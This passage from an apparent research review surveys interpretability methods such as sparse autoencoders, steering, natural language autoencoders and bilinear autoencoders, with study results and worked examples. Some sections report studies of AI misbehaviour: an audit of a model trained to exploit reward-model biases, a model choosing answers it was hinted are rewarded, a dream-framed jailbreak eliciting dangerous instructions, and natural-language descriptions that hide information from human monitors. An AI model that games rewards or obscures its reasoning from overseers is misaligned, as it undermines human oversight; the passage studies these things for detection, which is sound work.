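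They then showed 99 people rows of generated watches in which one coordinate varied. On average, 86% agreed on which part was changing, ranging from 73% to 96% across the coordinates. A second survey, of 300 people, tested whether the amounts also made sense, and people's judgements matched the model's values 85% of the time. The surveys correspond roughly to the two conditions for alignment, and the code did well on both.

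The surveys support only a narrow conclusion. Respondents had a diagram of the parts of a watch, which supplied the vocabulary. They also saw one coordinate at a time, so the surveys could not show whether a coordinate behaves differently on another watch. Sisodia and colleagues report that a plain autoencoder found no separate characteristics in these images and that an ordinary VAE mixed them, but the agreement figures cover only the supervised model, so they are better evidence for supervision than for autoencoders in general.

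Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026), in *From Embeddings to Exploration*, gave 16 computer scientists a two-dimensional map of a β-VAE's latent space, which they could use to generate images and see how a separate classifier labelled them. This map was more helpful than a static map of the data for working out what change to an image would alter the classifier's label, although the static map sometimes showed the boundaries between classes more clearly. People can evidently use a latent space this way without knowing what any coordinate means. The paper also describes an earlier tool, the Identikit Game, in which players change a β-VAE's coordinates to turn one image into another, much as in the slider task.

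Studies of other kinds of network suggest that people struggle to agree on what a dimension means. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), 432 people judged whether dimensions extracted from image networks captured meaning, visual properties, both or neither. On average, a person's answer matched the majority's only 65% of the time, and this question is easier than naming the dimension.

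### How many coordinates a person can handle

Ross and colleagues tested only codes with five or ten continuous coordinates, using small black-and-white pictures or simple curves as data. Even with such simple data, eight of the ten students complained that the percentage of agreement did not match how similar two digits looked. Photographs would need a better measure of similarity, and sound or medical records would first have to be presented in a form that people can compare at a glance.

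In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) studied the effect of adding coordinates by having 138 people rebuild faces with between one and ten sliders. The sliders controlled a generative network that is not an autoencoder. The distance to the target was hidden so that people would judge the match from the picture. Each extra slider raised the number of actions by an estimated 19%. It also lowered the odds of a higher interpretability rating by about 34%, so the odds with five sliders were about a fifth of those with one. Small preview images along each slider reduced the number of actions, but the researchers found no evidence that the previews made people faster or more accurate.

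Some of this decline may come from the sliders themselves. Dang and colleagues added sliders in order, starting with the direction in which the network's internal codes vary most, so each new slider controlled a less important direction than the one before. The sliders were also not fully disentangled, and clearer ones would probably take less effort to use. With those reservations, Dang and colleagues recommend showing people at most three to five sliders at once.

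Ordinary photographs vary in far more ways than that. Ross and colleagues suggest letting people label or group the sliders, but they suspect that nobody can hold a code with 100 coordinates in working memory unless only a few matter at a time.

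## Sparse autoencoders: whether one latent is one concept

People can comfortably handle three to five sliders, but a language model represents far more concepts than that. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a reader has to interpret just the few latents active on a given input, but this helps only if each latent stands for a single concept.

### Why activations mix concepts

A neuron, which is a single number in a model's activations, often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, using overlapping directions in the activation space, one for each concept.

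For example, two numbers can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. When only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its projections onto the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative values to zero leaves only the first concept. When two concepts are present, their projections are ½ each and the third is −1, so the same step leaves the right pair. But when all three are present, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none are present. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts occur together.

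An SAE tries to recover the separate directions. In the notation of Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, it turns an activation x into latents z and then into a reconstruction x̂:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc) and x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

The function σ sets small values to zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero latents)

Some versions penalise the sum of the latents instead, and others keep only the k largest. When a latent is active, it adds its own row of W_dec, called its decoder direction, to the reconstruction.

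### Labels written by another model

The loss does not name the latents or require them to be readable, so researchers usually have another language model label them. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, use a typical procedure:

1. Collect the passages of text on which a latent is most active.
2. Have a language model describe what these passages have in common.
3. Give the description to a second model, which predicts how active the latent will be on new passages.
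4. Score the label by the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

A label can score well by describing something that tends to accompany the concept. Such a label may fail when the data change (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). In an example from Huang and colleagues, the model had information that a user was male. Two of the relevant latents had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", although neither name appeared in the conversation. The labels fit the passages they were based on but are too narrow for what the latents seem to track.

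### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

The sparsity penalty can prevent a latent from matching a concept. Suppose a model represents texts about algebra as m + a and texts about geometry as m + g, where m stands for mathematics and the three vectors are perpendicular and equally long. If the SAE has only one latent for these texts, it does best with a direction for mathematics in general. With two, it can use m + a and m + g, and reconstruct every text perfectly with one active latent. Separate latents for m, a and g would be just as accurate but would need two active latents per text, which the penalty discourages. As the number of latents grows, a general concept therefore tends to split into narrower ones.

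In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how concepts such as tense and sentiment split across latents. A classifier's accuracy generally kept improving until it used about ten latents per concept.

In absorption, the general latent remains but does not activate on some examples of its concept. Chanin and colleagues, who named the problem in 2024, studied latents for the first letter of a word. A latent for "starts with S" may not activate on "short" if another latent responds specifically to that word. Let s be the direction for the letter and t the direction for the rest of the word, again perpendicular and of length 1. Representing "short" with a separate latent for each direction requires two active units. If the latent for "short" has the direction s + t instead, one active unit is enough, and the sum of the latents also falls from 2 to √2, about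 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way. Chanin and colleagues found absorption across hundreds of SAEs, and changing the size or sparsity of the code did not solve it.

Absorption is worse than splitting for someone interpreting the latents. Anyone who finds ten narrow latents knows that the concept is split, but the latent for "starts with S" looks correct on nearly every example, and its label doesn't show that it misses some words.

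The latents an SAE learns also depend on the random seed, because several codes can serve the objective equally well, as in the impossibility theorem for unlabelled data. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different seeds. Only 30% of the latents recurred across seeds. The others may still be meaningful, since each SAE may have found a different part of a larger set of real concepts. But a reader cannot treat the latents from one SAE as the model's own list of concepts.

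### Finding known concepts

Mueller and colleagues generated sentences from a grammar to test how well SAEs separate concepts. They generated 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other).

They could also correlate two values, such as science and positive sentiment, in the training sentences, with any correlation up to 1. The test sentences had no such correlation, so a latent that mixed the two would do badly on them.

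The researchers used two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained four kinds of SAE on their activations:

- ReLU SAEs, which set negative values to zero and penalise the sum of the rest
- Top-K SAEs, which keep only the 128 largest values
- SpADE, which activates latents by their distance from learned points
- sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which encode the difference between the activations of two sentences

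They compared these with public SAEs trained on ordinary text, with the raw neurons, and with linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier that learns from labelled examples how to weight the numbers in an activation to detect one concept.

For each concept value, the researchers picked the latent that correlated with it most strongly and averaged these correlations. Probes clearly beat every kind of SAE until the correlation between the two concept values in the training data reached 0.9. The probes' scores were steady up to 0.5 and then fell. The SSAEs scored lower but stayed steady even when the two values always occurred together. The public SAEs did about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences, so finding a concept may not require training data chosen to show it.

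The correlations were far from perfect because each concept was spread over many latents. This spread also made completeness low in the DCI scores, although disentanglement and informativeness were high for all the SAEs.

### Changing one concept alone

These scores suggest that changing one latent should not affect the other concepts. The researchers tested this by steering, which means setting a latent's activation to a chosen level and running the rest of the model. They set the best latent for each concept value to five times its highest activation in training, then used a probe on the final layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept value changed.

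Selectivity is a latent's effect on the value of its own concept, divided by the sum of its effects on the values of the other three concepts. Independence is the same effect divided by the sum of the effects that the other concepts' latents have on that value. The table gives averages.

| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia: independence | Selectivity | Gemma: independence | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
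| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

A latent for a domain can disturb seven unrelated values: two voices, two tenses and three sentiments. At a selectivity of 0.29, these values change on average about half as much as the target. At 0.84, the best average in the table, they change about 17% as much. Some latents scored higher, up to 1.29. Stronger correlation in the training data lowered some scores and raised others.

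Steering two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. This does not show that either latent controls a single concept. In the first section's rotated code for hearts, the effects of raising both coordinates also add up, although each coordinate changes both size and position.

The steering test used five times the maximum, which is far outside the model's normal range, and a smaller change might spill over less. The ReLU SAEs were also hardly sparse, with about half of their latents active on a typical input. The Top-K SAEs, with at least 97% of their latents at zero, had higher average selectivity than the ReLU SAEs in every comparison. On Gemma, however, the Top-K SAEs reconstructed less accurately, explaining about 78% of the variance against about 99% for ReLU.

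The choice of latents may also matter. Mueller and colleagues steered the latents that best detect a concept in the input, but Arad and colleagues had found in 2025 that these hardly overlap with the latents that control the concept in the model's output.

### SAEs against simpler methods

Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods, such as probes, to anyone who already knows which concept to look for. The main reason to use an SAE is that it may find concepts nobody thought to look for.

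SAEs had also done badly at controlling text. In AxBench, a benchmark Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model must follow an instruction while bringing in a given concept, such as baseball. A language model rates the result from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. SAEs scored below several simple baselines and far below prompting the model to mention the concept.

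Jørgensen and Hansen attribute much of this failure to poor labels. They labelled latents of Gemma 2 with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They gave a latent a tag if it was active on most posts with that tag and on few others. With these labels, steering worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, but did not match prompting. They consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

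Their result shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, but not that it has one for every concept a user might want, because they first removed latents with little influence on the output and then kept only the 50 best matches. The names also came from human tags, which gives up part of the advantage of a method that needs no labels.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested discovery more directly. They had an AI agent investigate a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Giving the agent an SAE did not reliably help it find the root cause. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but the agent's reports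 cited no latent for reward model bias. This SAE had been trained only on general text, whereas in an earlier study, an SAE trained on the model's own training data did help. A model may use a concept for which an SAE has no latent.

SAEs can be more useful for checking a specific explanation. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used SAE latents to trace the answer back through the network and found that a latent for "ends in 91", from the model's own earlier calculation, had outweighed one for "ends in 92". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes SAEs as a valuable tool.

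### Training the code to predict behaviour

An SAE learns to rebuild activations, which is only indirectly related to explaining what a model does. Huang and colleagues therefore train a sparse code to predict the model's behaviour. In their Predictive Concept Decoder (PCD), an encoder takes the activations in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and keeps 16 of 32,768 latents for each token (a word or part of a word). A decoder, a lightly retrained copy of the same model, takes those latents and a question about the model, and answers in words.

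The encoder never receives the question, so its latents have to be useful for many different questions. In the first stage of training, the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens of a web page from the latents of the previous 16. In the second stage, the decoder learns to answer questions about what the model assumes about a user, such as their marital status.

The PCD's latents received better label scores than those of SAEs when trained on fewer than 36 million tokens of text, but with more text, SAEs that kept 50 active latents overtook them. When the researchers added a known concept to the activations, the SAE was more likely than the PCD to have a directly relevant latent among the 16 best matches. Training for prediction thus did not make individual latents easier to read.

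The decoder's answers were more useful. In one test, users tricked the model into giving dangerous instructions by presenting them as part of a dream. The PCD identified the dangerous request in 50% of cases, while the other methods did so in fewer than 30%. With a different trick, the PCD succeeded more than three times as often when it was not restricted to 16 latents, so the sparse code had evidently lost information that the decoder needed.

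A reader can also check an answer against the latents behind it. When the model refused harmful requests, it usually mentioned the user's safety, but the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time. In 48 of 50 refusals, one of the most active latents had a label that mentioned legal contexts. This is weak support for the decoder's explanation, because the same label lists full stops, which occur in almost any text.

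A second case is more convincing because an experiment on the model itself supports the explanation. Llama often wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9. The decoder's output mentioned dates or times in about 30% of such comparisons, and latents for dates were among the most active in over 90%. Other researchers had already found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error.

### Codes written in English

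Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid the labelling step because their code is English text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Because gradients cannot pass through sampled words, the verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error.

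This reward does not require the text to make sense, so the researchers first train both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and then penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that style. The summaries alone let the reconstructor recover 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. After full training, NLAs for three Claude models recovered 60 to 80%.

In the audit where SAEs did not help, agents with an NLA could find the root cause even without access to the model's training data. NLAs also helped when an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

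The descriptions can also contain information missing from the model's direct answers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested Qwen3-8B on judging when a book was written, a blog author's age group and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself.

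### Whether a readable code is a faithful one

Many of the claims in these descriptions are false. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were plausible, but only 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes, and found that claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true.

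Good reconstruction does not guarantee true claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for the first stage of training. Training was otherwise the same as for an ordinary natural language autoencoder.

| Summaries used at the start | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims after the summaries | Plausible claims at the end |
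|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed the activations almost equally well, although one made about a tenth as many plausible claims. For the ordinary NLA, training for reconstruction made the descriptions less plausible. One likely reason is that reconstruction depends mostly on a small part of each description. Even when Claude had to write falsehoods, it usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached 67%. This experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and its NLAs made far fewer plausible claims than the one for Opus 4.6.

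In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested specific claims in a public NLA's descriptions by replacing one at a time with a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. It got detectably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound on the share of claims that matter, since the test often misses ones that do. The reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of a description and not on its details.

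Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a person learns from the text what the activation contains. If the verbaliser swaps the words "rewarded" and "penalised" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing the activation, every score stays the same, but a person reads the opposite of what the activation contains. Similarly, an autoencoder can mix all the coordinates of its code without changing the reconstruction if the decoder undoes the mixing.

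It is less clear how often such private codes arise in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them. Translating the descriptions into French or reordering their points hardly affected the reconstruction. Dingeto found them in all five standard training runs on artificial data, where the true content of every activation was known. There, the reconstructor relied on certain false statements that were of little use to an independently trained reconstructor. Denamganaï found signs of a private code in one of two public NLAs.

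A description can identify an activation and still be inaccurate, even if it doesn't use a private code. Denamganaï gave a language model an NLA's description and asked it to choose the true account of a conversation from several that differed in one or two claims. On a scale where 0 is the score with shuffled descriptions and 100% is a perfect ranking, the language model scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. When given the conversation itself, it scored 92 to 100%. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, which is closer to what the NLA's training rewards.

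Directly rewarding true claims helps somewhat. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model check the claims during the last 50 steps of training, and more of the checkable claims were true. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. This method can check only claims about the text, not the claims about the model's own processing that are most valuable to a reader.

Experiments on the model can test such claims. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but gave it a hint that even numbers earn a reward, and it usually chose an even one. They changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's description, rebuilt the activation and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice but argue that it need not represent a belief about rewards. It could equally represent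 the prompt's instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer, since the same change would affect either one.

Claims about why a model gave an answer are harder still. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to establish whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing also found that descriptions became no better at revealing a hint's influence after the first 100 training steps. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would otherwise have done. Denamganaï's probe shows that the activations of at least two models do contain some of that information, although the descriptions omit it.

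## Sparse autoencoders: how continuous quantities are represented

Most of the concepts in the previous section, such as tense or the first letter of a word, take a few separate values. Other concepts vary gradually, like temperature, or repeat in a cycle, like the days of the week. An SAE has to represent all of them with fixed directions, each multiplied by a nonnegative latent.

### Curves and loops in a language model

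*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) looked for such quantities in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where each activation has 4,096 numbers. For the days of the week, principal component analysis of activations from 420 sentences, each giving a time and a day, showed a loop with neighbouring days next to each other. Temperatures and ages formed lines, years formed a helix, and colours formed a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. The researchers call these shapes concept manifolds, but say it remains open whether the shapes are manifolds in the strict mathematical sense.

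The shapes also affect what the model writes. The researchers shifted the activation of a sentence about temperature in small steps, from the average for one temperature range to the average for the next. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" changed smoothly.

### Two ways to encode the week

Suppose the seven days of the week lie 51.4 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees. An SAE can represent this circle in two different ways.

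In compact capture, a small group of latents spans the plane of the circle, and the same group serves every day. Two directions span a plane, but two latents that can't be negative reach only the points between their directions, unless a constant offset shifts the circle. Three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees avoid this problem. For a day at angle θ, the latent whose direction is at angle α takes the value

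z = ⅔ (1 + cos(θ − α))

The constant parts cancel because the three directions add up to zero, and the rest adds up to exactly (cos θ, sin θ). Like ring coding, this code is continuous around the whole circle. But the first latent has the value 1.08 on both Tuesday and Sunday, so it does not identify the day without the other two.

In shattering, each latent covers its own piece of the circle. Seven latents, one for each day, would be easy to label, and only one would need to be active at a time, which suits the sparsity penalty. But an activation halfway between two days, perhaps from a sentence about late Monday evening, would be at least 0.43 away from anything a single latent can reconstruct. The code also has to switch from one latent to the next at some point on the circle.

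### Jumps from the activation rule

The encoder computes a score for each latent, and an activation rule turns the scores into the code. ReLU only sets negative scores to zero, so a latent's value rises gradually from zero as its score increases. JumpReLU sets every score below a learned threshold to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.499 gives 0 and a score of 0.501 gives 0.501. TopK keeps only the k highest scores, so the code can jump when two scores nearly tie for the last place.

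Take the seven latents for the days, with k = 1, and let each score be the cosine of the angle between the activation and the latent's direction. The activation moves from just before the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday to just after it:

| Angle of the activation | Monday's score | Tuesday's score | Code (Monday, Tuesday) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.6° | 0.902 | 0.900 | (0.902, 0) |
| 25.8° | 0.900 | 0.902 | (0, 0.902) |

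The activation moves by 0.0035, but its reconstruction moves by 0.78, over 200 times as far. The loop does not cause this break, because two latents can tie in the same way along the line of temperatures, for which a continuous code exists. The size of the jump depends on the tied scores, so a tie between scores near zero causes only a small one.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes ReLU and TopK as finding the allowed code closest to a list of scores. ReLU allows every list without negative numbers. This set is closed and convex, meaning it contains its boundary and the straight line between any two of its points, so the closest code changes continuously as the scores change. TopK allows only lists with at most k non-zero numbers. For two latents and k = 1, these lists form two arms that meet at zero. Scores of (0.9, 0.9) are equally close to both arms,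 so a small change in either score can make the closest code jump from one arm to the other.

When latents have nearly equal scores, adding noise to the scores, as a VAE does to its code, can change which latents TopK selects. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that noise before the TopK step scrambled the selection and ruined reconstruction. Across a twelvefold range of noise, reconstruction got worse as the selection became more scrambled.

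### Shapes with a known answer

Bhalla and colleagues first built data from known shapes to find out when an SAE captures a shape compactly. They used six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments, and placed these 48 shapes in random directions in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and k between 3 and 25 on two million of these sums.

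The compact capture score measures how much of a shape's variation a few selected latents reconstruct on their own. The number of latents selected for each shape is about the dimension of the flat space that contains it (two for a circle, three for a sphere).

At low k, unrelated shapes shared latents. At intermediate k, small groups of latents spanned individual shapes. At high k, many redundant latents were active for every point, and overlapping sets of latents covered different parts of a shape. The researchers call this mixed regime dilution.

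The score peaked near k = 4, which is too few latents for the SAE to fully capture all four shapes in a sum. Given the dimensions the researchers give for the shapes, capturing four of them takes about ten latents on average. The groups of latents were easiest to tell apart at k between about 8 and 16, which fits this estimate better.

The paper also proves that an ideal sparse encoder would capture a shape compactly under three conditions. The SAE must reconstruct the shape well, it must have exactly as many latents as are needed to span the flat space containing the shape, and no two directions in the whole SAE may overlap much. For a circle, the cosine between any two directions must be below 1/3. An SAE with one latent per day violates this, because the directions for neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62. Real encoders are much simpler than the ideal one, so the theorem does not guarantee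 that they capture a shape compactly, even when the conditions hold.

### Dilution in Llama

For the test on Llama, Bhalla and colleagues trained ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, along with two variants of TopK, on 500 million tokens. Each SAE had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The main analysis used only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

Averaged over the shapes and the SAEs, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the shape's dimension, before levelling off. No small group of latents was enough to capture a shape, so the SAEs were in the diluted regime, where a shape often involves about ten times as many latents as its dimension.

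A few principal components described the same shapes well, so compact descriptions exist. The comparison somewhat favours principal component analysis, because the researchers fitted it to the sentences about each concept, while the SAEs learned from general text.

### What a single latent shows

A latent's label can be accurate without making it clear that the latent helps represent a continuous quantity. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, for example, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the temperature curve, and one about extreme heat is active at the other. A reader would not guess from either label that the model represents temperature on a continuous scale. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that depended on the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the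 decade.

Changing a single latent can also have unexpected effects. Suppose someone adds the Thursday direction, at full strength, to an activation for Monday on the circle of days. Thursday is at 154.3 degrees, so the sum is (0.10, 0.43). This point is well inside the circle, 0.45 from the centre, in a direction halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such effects explain why steering with single latents often works badly. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by repeating the earlier steering experiments, and Jørgensen and Hansen had traced much of the failure to poor labels.

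They have better evidence for a related explanation of why SAEs learn different latents in different training runs. If a curve can be cut into pieces in many equally good ways, different runs will cut the same curve into different pieces. When they compared SAEs of different designs, the directions of the latents matched only weakly, but the latents' activity on the points of a single shape matched closely.

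### The geometry that each design assumes

Hindupur and colleagues had argued a year earlier that the activation rule determines which concepts an SAE can find. A latent can represent a single concept only if the region where it is active matches the region the concept occupies.

| Rule | Where a latent is active | Concepts that it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | on one side of a flat boundary | those that no flat boundary separates from the rest |
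| TopK | in a range of directions | those that need more than k latents |

Suppose texts about cold, mild and hot weather lie in that order along a line. With ReLU, one latent can be active only for hot weather and another only for cold, but any latent that is active for mild weather is also active for hot or cold weather. TopK can sometimes separate mild weather from both, because it keeps only the largest activations, and other latents can have larger activations at each end of the line. But TopK allows the same number of active latents for every input, although one concept may need a single latent and another a dozen.

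*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), the researchers' summary of the work, describes tests of both predictions. On clusters of points in a plane, ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK all did badly on a cluster that no straight line could separate from the others. When the clusters differed in dimension, TopK had large reconstruction errors on those with more than k dimensions. The SAEs showed the same weaknesses on activations from a small language model and an image model.

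Hindupur and colleagues therefore designed SpADE, the SAE based on distances to learned points. It replaces its scores with the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. These lists form a convex set, so the code has no jumps. The number of active latents can also vary. In their tests, SpADE handled both kinds of cluster well.

SpADE does less well when an activation combines several concepts. An activation for a hot Monday can be far from one for a cold Monday, so a latent that responds to closeness tends to learn the combination instead of the day. Bhalla and colleagues prove a version of this for two shapes in perpendicular spaces. If the learned points cover the combined data closely, they cannot lie close to either shape alone. On Llama, SpADE explained only about 62% of the variance.

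### Finding groups of latents after training

If a curve is spread over many latents, a researcher can try to reconstruct it. Latents for the same shape tend to depend on each other. In compact capture they are active together, and in shattering, when one is active the others are not.

Bhalla and colleagues measure this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They record only whether each latent is active (s = 1) or not (s = −1), and fit

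p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j after allowing for all the others. The method then groups latents with strong links, whether positive or negative.

In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, both this method and a simpler measure of how often one latent is active when another is separated the three groups clearly. Comparing the latents' directions did not work, because latents that cover different parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Once the days group was known, projecting the activations onto the space spanned by its three directions recovered the loop more faithfully than plotting the latents' values.

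The method found the groups for temperature, colours and political bias in one SAE without using labels. It also found a scale nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain measurements in scientific text are. But in the diluted regime, the links have mixed signs and the groups become hard to tell apart. Bhalla and colleagues consider the search an unreliable workaround until better autoencoders exist.

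### Bilinear autoencoders

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use latents that can each cover a whole curve or surface. An ordinary latent depends on one weighted sum of the activation's numbers. A bilinear latent adds up squares of such sums:

z = c₁(w₁·x)² + c₂(w₂·x)² + …

For the days, let w₁ and w₂ be the two axes of the plane, with c₁ = c₂ = 1. Then z = cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 for every day, so one latent represents the whole week. The two sums w₁·x and w₂·x give the position on the circle, which identifies the day. The latent is a polynomial, so it has no threshold or competition that could make it jump.

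The decoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of entries in the activation, rather than the activation itself. These products are the same for an activation x and its negative −x, so the code cannot distinguish the two.

Dooms and colleagues compared three versions on Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, using 8,192 latents:

- Atomic latents have a single square.
- Composite latents combine a limited number of squares, about 16 on average.
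- Quadratic latents can combine all the available squares.

The quadratic version reconstructed activations most accurately, and the atomic version least accurately. The quadratic version was the hardest to analyse because most of its latents depended on nearly all the dimensions of the activation, whereas five dimensions were enough to describe most composite latents well. Limiting the number of squares therefore makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate but produces latents that a person might be able to understand.

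Across most layers and versions, the bilinear autoencoders had lower error than an ordinary TopK SAE with k = 32. This comparison favours them because it measures error on the products, which only they were trained to reconstruct, and because their sparsity penalty sets no fixed limit on the number of active latents.

A composite latent is still harder to interpret than an ordinary one, since its value gives little information about where the activation lies on the surface. Dooms and colleagues plot each latent's examples in its three most important dimensions. In one plot, the word "drug" lies between coffee, smoking and alcohol. In another, the parts of "U.S." form small clusters. The researchers can find these dimensions from the network's weights, without running any text through it. But they selected these plots by hand, and about 10% of the latents were active too broadly to be interesting.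 They have not yet tested whether changing a latent changes the model's output as its plot suggests.

Bilinear latents are no more stable than ordinary ones. When autoencoders differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, their individual latents agreed by 15 to 50%, while the spaces they covered agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity. Computing time also grows with the square of the number of latents, which could make very large codes slow to compute.

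Another option, the block-sparse featurizer, groups ordinary straight directions into small blocks. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes a version that keeps the k blocks with the largest overall length and lets all the numbers inside each block vary freely. Moving around the circle of days would not change the length of its block, so the code would change smoothly, though it could still jump if two blocks tied in length. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applied blocks to image networks and found concepts that typically had two to four dimensions. However, *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that even when a concept could fit in one block, training may not put it there, and proposes using labelled objects to guide the blocks.

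### Whether a latent responds to similar texts

Looking only at examples that activate a latent doesn't show which similar texts fail to activate it. To find such texts, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, show a language model 15 examples that activate a latent and ask it for ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. The method doesn't use a label for the latent, so a bad label can't be the reason a text fails to activate it.

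Average sensitivity in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. This decline would make sense if larger SAEs cut concepts into smaller pieces, but absorption could also cause it. In one of the largest SAEs, 1,347 of the latents tested had labels that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth.

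Flaws in the new texts do not seem to explain the failures. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% for real examples. The averages probably overstate how well the SAEs perform, because Tian and colleagues left out latents that were too rare or that did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs.

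Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, connect such failures to near ties in TopK, where the lowest score kept and the highest score rejected differ by less than 0.01. They trained SAEs of three sizes on GPT-2, with three values of k, and checked whether the latents active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. The table gives averages over the three sizes for rare latents, which are active on 0.5 to 5% of inputs.

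| k | Sensitivity of rare latents | Inputs with a near tie |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

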